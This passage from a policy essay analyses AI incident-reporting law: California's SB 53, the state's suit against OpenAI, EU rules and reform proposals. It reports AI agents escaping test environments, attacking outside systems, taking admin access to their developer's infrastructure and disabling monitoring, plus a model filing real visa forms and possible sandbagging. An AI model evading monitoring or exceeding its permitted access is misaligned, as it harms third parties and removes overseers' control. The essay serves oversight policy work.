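The threshold better explains these four cases. California's list already includes loss of control, but only when somebody dies or is injured. If the legislature deleted that condition, the duty would still be specific, and it would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the other three incidents. Legislators would not have needed to foresee that some 700 agents would cooperate in an attack. Governor Gavin Newsom seems to agree. In September he told state agencies to recommend how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies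 to develop new AI safety plans*.

Without the injury condition, however, the state and the developer would have to argue about what "loss of control" means. A developer could say that it misconfigured a test and that its agents carried out the assigned task in the wrong place. An official can establish whether an injury occurred, so removing the condition would make the duty broader but somewhat harder to enforce.

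Other incidents support the view that a list will always miss something. The attorney general alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These incidents happened inside OpenAI, so a list that California wrote in response to the Hugging Face incident could easily miss them by focusing on attacks against outsiders.

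The EU's experience fits neither explanation well. The Commission's guidelines and the Code have no injury condition for cybersecurity breaches, and at least on LawAI's reading they cover attacks by models. OpenAI reported one attack but not the other, although they happened within about two months of each other. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, in which case the problem was the vague word "serious". But OpenAI may also have found out about RubyGems late, decided that the Act did not cover the models involved, or thought the attempts to steal credentials too minor to report. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without knowing when OpenAI discovered the incident and what its staff thought of it.

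A general duty would have formally covered all four incidents, but whether it would have given officials a useful warning depends on what OpenAI knew in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, a general duty would have required a report while there was still time to prevent the attack. If they missed the signs, the company would have had nothing to report unless the duty also covered what it should have known. The state does not say which happened in the introduction to its complaint, perhaps because it lacks the records to determine this.

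### What developers volunteered

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies and their victims. The order of events resembles what economists call unravelling, in which each disclosure makes the remaining companies' silence look worse. Anthropic and Meta may have held back known incidents until OpenAI's announcement made silence awkward, or they may have searched their records only after hearing what had happened at OpenAI. If one company's disclosure leads others to search their records or disclose incidents, a law that secures the first report could bring in several more.

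Companies can also stop volunteering information at any time. OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment in September, but LawAI warns that a developer may change its mind for internal or competitive reasons and that other developers may be less willing to report.

On 21 August, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53, becoming the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. Constantin says OpenAI had once opposed the law. Engadget dates this opposition to 2024, when the bill at issue was SB 1047, a broader predecessor that Newsom vetoed. OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout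 a model's development.

Requiring developers to monitor would address an important weakness in SB 53, whose reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI learned of this one from its victim. However, the wording that Engadget quotes doesn't require developers to report what they find. OpenAI's definition would also exclude the attack on its own infrastructure, since no third party was affected, and it might exclude agents that disable monitoring. OpenAI wrote the definition soon after the attack on Hugging Face, so it illustrates how a specific list can follow the last incident too closely.

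State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. According to CalMatters, it would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, and would have clarified developers' legal liability. An auditor might have noticed a weak test environment before the agents escaped from it. This supports safety rules but does not settle how the state should define a reportable incident.

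### California's suit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without waiting for the legislature to amend SB 53. The caption of his complaint cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, starting at section 17200) and a public nuisance law (Civil Code section 3494). Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without permission. The word "unlawful" might let the state rely on a breach of another statute, including SB 53. But the state could hardly rely on OpenAI's failure to file an incident report, because the state has said that the attack was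 below the threshold.

In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing harms a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI's disclosures matter much less to this claim, because the state could make the same accusation even if OpenAI had reported every incident within an hour.

The first claim therefore contains most of the dispute about information. The state calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading: that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, continued despite evidence that its containment was too weak, and broke its own internal policies. It would have been harder to sue a developer for deception if the developer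 had promised less.

Much of the evidence in the introduction comes from OpenAI itself. The attorney general cites the company's admission of more than 80 losses of control and its statement that it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, he also uses two later publications against the company: the October report on agents that could disable monitoring, and a research report about a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He quotes current and former employees who see "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control.

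Other developers' lawyers will probably notice how the state has used these publications. If a voluntary report can become evidence in a lawsuit, a company gains more by staying silent, which is lawful for any incident not on the list. A clear duty to report would remove that choice and partly protect the most candid developers from being the easiest to sue.

In the complaint, 80 is the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. The Vanguard USA quotes the attorney general's office calling the July attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds more like 80 attacks. IBTimes UK notes that the figure is OpenAI's own count and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the cases may have been alarming and others trivial. Under a general duty, OpenAI would have had to decide which were material, and the state could have challenged its decisions.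 The state now has the total but, by its own account, few of the details.

The state is asking for $2,500 per proven violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted one for each of a million people who read a misleading promise, each would owe $2.5 billion. Both counts are hypothetical, and it is far from certain that the court could use the second. A court order might matter more than the penalty. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

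### Promises in a developer's own framework

The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies is close to what SB 53 covers, since that law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. Breaching a published framework could cost OpenAI up to $1 million, compared with the $2,500 the state is seeking per defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI broke only unpublished policies, the state could not rely on SB 53's duty to follow the framework. It would have to argue that OpenAI's public statements were misleading because the company did not follow its own rules in private.

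Some promises are much easier to enforce than others. An official can check the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk assessments by looking for the documents, but a court would need OpenAI's internal records, and experts to interpret them, to decide whether a test environment was strong enough in July.

Developers can also change their frameworks. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the attack. A regulator would want a company to improve its rules after a failure, but the company can also use the revision to make its promises vaguer. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change, so the state can compare the two versions. The state should still judge the company's conduct in July by the version that applied then.

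### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem common to the major laboratories. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. OpenAI's argument might help its defence by showing that it was no more careless than other competent developers, but it might also help the state argue that the whole industry knew of the danger and that the attack was foreseeable.

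The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe selected incidents in general terms. According to Myrow, OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can hold many briefings and hand over few documents. But the company has more control over what officials learn in a briefing than under a subpoena, where officials choose what information to demand.

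Other officials have used general laws in the same way. Fifteen states other than California wrote to OpenAI to demand that it preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it can show that they are safe. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states believe the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was internal and never public. Officials who depend on published accounts can easily get such details wrong.

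The demand to preserve records may be the most useful part of that letter, because a later investigation will need them. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times.

No court had ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case on 17 November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter later that week. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence to the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may not get that account if the case settles before trial.

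## Combining a list, a catch-all clause and powers to check

A list of reportable events can miss an unfamiliar failure, and under a general duty the state has to prove that the failure was material. The main reform proposals therefore combine a longer list with broader reporting or new powers to check what developers report.

### LawAI's amendments to SB 53

LawAI, short for the Institute for Law & AI, would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they happen, even if they harm nobody:

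- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changing or copying them without permission
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributes to through one of the law's catastrophic risks, such as a biological weapon, or through automated AI research. The minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would no longer apply.

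LawAI's wording uses observable events instead of the vague test of whether an incident "demonstrates" greater catastrophic risk. Engineers can usually tell whether a model got past a control, and logs can prove it in court. But red-teamers routinely get models to bypass controls, so a statute with this wording would need an exception for tests meant to provoke that behaviour.

The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation, but it would have to hear about a new kind of failure before it could add it. LawAI would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model, so that a frontier developer would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training. LawAI expects that more efficient training methods will soon give models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations the abilities of today's best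 models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's clear scope but warns that a fixed threshold can stop matching the abilities it was meant to capture.

LawAI proposes a catch-all clause for whatever the list still leaves out. Developers would have to report near misses and any other incident they believe is material to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that the clause can be broad without creating legal uncertainty, because a developer has to report only what it believes to be material.

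An incident at Anthropic shows what a longer list might miss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the company's disclosure in October that a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Nobody stole weights or disrupted infrastructure, and submitting a public form is probably not a cyberattack. Whether the model got around a control depends on whether Anthropic had set one. An official concerned about agents acting outside their tests would still want to know, and Anthropic did tell the government.

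The catch-all clause has the usual weakness of a subjective trigger, because a developer whose managers never form an opinion has nothing to report. LawAI's proposal partly makes up for this by requiring quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk. A developer would have to include any conclusion it had reached that a model already had a potentially catastrophic ability or would probably gain one. If a risk later rose substantially above the level last reported, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the state.

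### California's recommendations of November 2026

The state published its own proposals on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote them in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reports that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Wiblin, who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody.

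After 48 hours, a company may know little more than that something went wrong. A short deadline is therefore most useful if the law also requires a fuller report later, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Under SB 53, a follow-up report is optional. If legislators shortened the deadline and changed nothing else, officials might get earlier reports that contain less information.

Large developers would also have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This is a specific duty to disclose something outsiders cannot see. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot evade the duty by relabelling the work.

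The plan would also put the burden of proof on the companies. If a company could not show that it was following the safety rules, a court might require it to do so before continuing development. This would help officials more in enforcing safety standards than in enforcing disclosure duties, because a company can show that it ran a required test but cannot easily show that it is hiding nothing.

None of this was law by late November. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has also pledged to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

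Trying to bring the law into force sooner may weaken its final text. Wiblin explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds vote in each house, so the strictest rules would be harder to pass. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

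The federal government has made a broader demand with less detail. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Hoefer adds that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Until officials define "incident", developers have to decide for themselves what the demand covers.

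### Records and detection

All the ways of checking a disclosure depend on records, which can prove when staff saw a test result and what they did next. LawAI would require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. However, a strange score may look unimportant until a second test explains it, and by then the company may have deleted the transcripts as a matter of routine. A duty to keep all safety test records for a fixed period would avoid this problem but require more storage.

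LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage wilful blindness. Some evidence suggests that developers miss incidents they could find. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after the attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

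"Reasonable" is an open standard, but an inspector can measure how well detection works. Suppose an inspector stages 20 harmless breakouts without warning the monitoring team, and the team notices 12, or 60%. If the developer reported six real incidents that year, the true number was probably closer to ten. The estimate is rough, and staged breakouts can imitate only failures that someone has already thought of. But without such a test, officials cannot tell whether a year without reports was safe or the monitoring did not work.

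### Information requests

An information request lets the regulator choose what the company must answer. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the models itself. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the same maximum as for other breaches. To prove that an answer was incomplete, officials need to show that it left out something the question covered, but not that the missing fact was material to safety.

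Britain has no such power over AI models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in the country's rules, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

Information requests fail when officials do not know what to ask, as the EPA found with DuPont. Regulators can reduce this risk by putting the same questions to every developer. Charnock and colleagues offer a suitable list, which includes whether a developer has tested its model's ability to consistently fool its monitors, how long models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Officials can compare companies' answers with each other and with any internal records that later come out.

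A request can only produce information that a company already knows. LawAI would therefore let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to investigate specified questions. The office could also compel records and testimony, and examine AI systems with the help of outside experts. The power to order an investigation may be the most useful of these when a test result is ambiguous, because the state could have the test run again instead of arguing about what the first result meant.

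### Independent auditors

Without an auditor, officials learn how careful a company is mostly from the company's own description. An auditor with access to the company's staff and systems can observe this and testify about it later. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

The Illinois law requires independent audits. In 2026 California passed two laws that set up a market for them. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November recommendations would require large developers to use such auditors. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the auditors would turn the state's safety standards into test procedures, assess models continuously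 and send regulators their unredacted findings.

Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they get more work.

Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the report costs the auditor $1 million on average. If the auditor leaves out the bad news, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out and the state revokes a licence worth $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to leave out the bad news.

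Under the November recommendations, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough, which would make a soft report riskier. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself. If it did, an auditor would no longer lose its client by writing a harsh report, and the auditor in the example would do better by reporting honestly.

A shortage of experts is harder to fix. Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. Experts also move between advising on regulation and working for the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, though these moves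 are no evidence that the contributors' advice was biased.

### Employees who contradict their employer

Employees can report facts to the state that no official knew to ask about, and their testimony can help prove what managers knew. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the California law extends existing protections to people who report catastrophic risks as well as legal violations, requires internal reporting channels, and lets employees go directly to the authorities. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making employers post employees' rights at work.

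The main gap is that the protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). An engineer in another department, a contractor or a former employee may know just as much about those risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The November recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former employees.

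In the earlier example, five employees knew about a hidden event and there was a 30% chance that at least one would report it. If three contractors also know and are equally likely to report it, the chance rises to 44%. Under a general duty with a 30% chance of proof and a $1 million penalty, the company's expected penalty rises from $90,000 to about $132,000. That is still less than the $200,000 the company gains by staying silent, so protecting more people does not make this company report unless the state can also prove its case more easily.

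A catch-all clause would strengthen whistleblower protections. The Institute for Law & AI notes that any employee who reports a breach of SB 53's requirements is protected, because the breach is a legal violation. A developer can currently stay silent about an unlisted danger without breaking the law, so an employee who reveals it must rely on the narrower rule for catastrophic risks. If a general duty made that silence illegal, any employee who reported it would be protected.

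### Signed statements

US law treats a false statement more severely than silence, so legislators could require named people to say whether they know of anything that should be reported. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 takes this approach to company accounts by requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can face up to ten years in prison.

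In an AI law, a signed statement would turn a possible omission into a claim that the state can compare with emails and test records. It would also force managers to form an opinion. But chief executives may sincerely sign a false statement because nobody told them about the problem, much as Goldman Sachs's London compliance team never heard about the notice to Fabrice Tourre. So the people who run the tests should sign as well. Their employer can pressure them, though a written refusal to sign would be a warning.

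### Safe harbours for those who report

California's lawsuit has shown developers that prosecutors can use their voluntary reports against them. A safe harbour reduces that risk by waiving some or all penalties for those who report. LawAI points to aviation as a model. In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can file a report with a NASA programme, which removes identifying details before sharing it. If the pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

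This programme protects individuals, while an AI law would mainly protect companies. Other crew members and radar records can also reveal a pilot's mistake, so reporting is the safer choice for the pilot. An AI developer may expect its mistake to stay secret, so even complete forgiveness may not persuade it to report.

LawAI suggests a softer version for the EU, in which the Commission would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would monitor them instead of sanctioning them. But officials cannot know whether a company has reported everything. A company could earn leniency by reporting ten minor incidents and hiding a serious one. A safer rule would give leniency only for the reported incident and withdraw it if the company had left out something important.

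### The case against a broad duty

A common objection to a broad duty is that companies cannot know what the law requires. The Reason Foundation values SB 53's narrowness partly because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. LawAI replies that listed events are clear and that the catch-all clause depends on the developer's own opinion. This answers the complaint that an honest company could break the law without knowing it, but a company whose staff disagree about an event would still face uncertainty. Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples, and legislators could limit the penalty for a first breach of the catch-all clause.

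Opponents can also object that the state will receive more reports than it can review. *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A regulator can make triage easier by having developers mark their most important results. In the earlier example, five developers sent 2,000 doubtful results a year to analysts who could examine 500. If each developer marked its 20 most important results every quarter, the analysts could read all 400 and leave the others until they had a reason to look. If a developer marked trivial results and left a frightening one unmarked, its internal records could show that it had considered the unmarked one more important.

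Developers might also challenge a broad duty as compelled speech under the US First Amendment. Wiblin expects California's plan to face free speech claims, claims that the state is regulating beyond its borders, and due process challenges to the shutdown power. US courts are generally more lenient toward laws that make companies state uncontroversial facts than toward laws that make them give opinions on disputed questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that requiring online businesses to assess how their services might harm children probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments went to the state and not the public. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech.

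These rulings threaten the catch-all clause more than the list, because the list asks for facts, such as "an agent entered another company's system on Tuesday", while the clause asks for opinions, such as "this result bears materially on public safety". LawAI's clause reduces legal uncertainty by relying on the developer's opinion, but this may make it more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Legislators could require developers to report only the facts they think important, and not to explain the risk. They should also write the statute so that the list survives if a court strikes down the catch-all clause. The chemicals law gives some reassurance, since it has required companies to report "substantial risk" for about fifty years.

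A broad duty is also a heavier burden for smaller firms. If record-keeping, monitoring and quarterly reports cost $2 million a year, they take 0.4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 10% at one that earns $20 million. The usual reply is that few small firms can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most start-ups fall outside the law. LawAI's amendments would not change this, because they extend the duty to more of a frontier developer's models and not to more companies.

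But that exemption leaves a gap. Matias and Zhang describe work from June 2026 in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. A duty on small developers would add little to such reporting, because developers often cannot see how people use models that anyone can download. Reports from victims and security researchers would probably reveal more.

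### A combined clause

The following draft combines the tools. It assumes the current definition of a frontier developer, and "the Office" is California's Office of Emergency Services.

1. A frontier developer must report the following events involving any of its models, even if they harm nobody, within 48 hours of learning facts that would lead a reasonable developer to believe they have occurred:
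   - (a) somebody, or a model, copies unreleased weights without permission
   - (b) a model gets round a control that the developer set, except in a test designed to provoke this whose effects stay inside the test environment
   - (c) a model enters a computer system without its owner's permission
2. Every quarter, the developer must list the safety tests it planned, ran, repeated or cancelled, with the results and the reason for each cancellation, and mark the 20 entries it considers most important.
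3. With each list, the head of safety and the leader of every testing team must separately state whether they know of any other fact that, in their opinion, bears materially on public safety, and disclose it. If one of them forms such an opinion between lists, the developer must report the fact within ten days.
4. The developer must maintain reasonable procedures for detecting the events in paragraph 1 and keep its safety test records for five years. A court will presume that the developer knew what the records contain, unless the developer proves otherwise.
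5. The Office may demand records and testimony, order the developer to investigate a question, and appoint an independent auditor at the developer's expense.
6. A developer that reports on time pays a reduced penalty for any earlier violation that the report reveals.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 set out specific duties, and paragraph 3 is the catch-all clause. The other paragraphs help the state discover or prove a breach, or make developers better off reporting than staying silent.

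### The five test events under the clause

The clause covers at least part of each of the five invented events, but the state could enforce it much more easily for some than for others.

| Event | Paragraph that applies | Evidence if the developer stays silent | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights | 1(a) | Access logs, and messages that show when staff knew enough | A theft that reasonable monitoring did not detect |
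| An agent under test enters another company's systems | 1(c), and 1(b) if it escaped its test environment | Logs at the developer and the victim | An intrusion that neither company notices |
| A test gives ambiguous signs that the model held back | 2 for the score, and 3 if a signatory thinks it material | A missing or altered entry, or a message that contradicts a signed statement | Whether the model really held back |
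| Staff disagree about a danger threshold | 3, if a dissenter is a signatory | The dissenter's messages and signed statement | Dissent among staff who sign nothing |
| The firm decides not to run a revealing test | 2, if the firm had planned the test | The planning document | A test that somebody considered but never planned |

Under California law, the developer would have to report the theft and the intrusion within two days, without any argument about catastrophic risk. The developer could still dispute the intrusion by claiming that the other company had allowed access, but that company could answer the claim.

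For the ambiguous test, the main improvement is in what officials can observe. They would see a score far below the previous model's and could order the company to investigate, but they could not punish a testing team that sincerely thought the score was meaningless. The state would therefore probably learn about the problem but would be unlikely to prove a breach of paragraph 3, which may be acceptable if the main aim is early warning.

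In the case of the disagreement, the outcome depends on who signs. Suppose silence is again worth $200,000 to the company, the state has a 30% chance of hearing about the disagreement, and a team leader's signed statement and messages raise the chance of proof from 30% to 80%. With a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty for silence rises from $90,000 to $240,000, so reporting becomes the cheaper choice. If the only dissenters are junior researchers, who don't have to sign, the company may disclose nothing and still comply. Requiring every researcher to sign would close that gap but produce many more statements to read.

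This combination is still weakest at detecting cancelled tests. Once companies know that a planned test leaves a record, managers may discuss risky tests only in conversation and put only the safe ones in the plan. The clause would then catch only careless companies. An auditor might discover some of these decisions by asking testers what they would have liked to test and comparing their answers with the list, and employees might reveal others. But if a manager and a lawyer agree in private never to propose a test, there may be no record of the decision, and a larger fine would not solve that problem.

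Anthropic's visa applications would probably fall under paragraph 3, because the team leader would know about them and could hardly call them unimportant once the government knew. Before then, a leader might honestly have thought that 20 unfinished forms were a harmless bug. The catch-all clause would leave that judgment to the leader, and the state could challenge it only with evidence of what the leader believed at the time.
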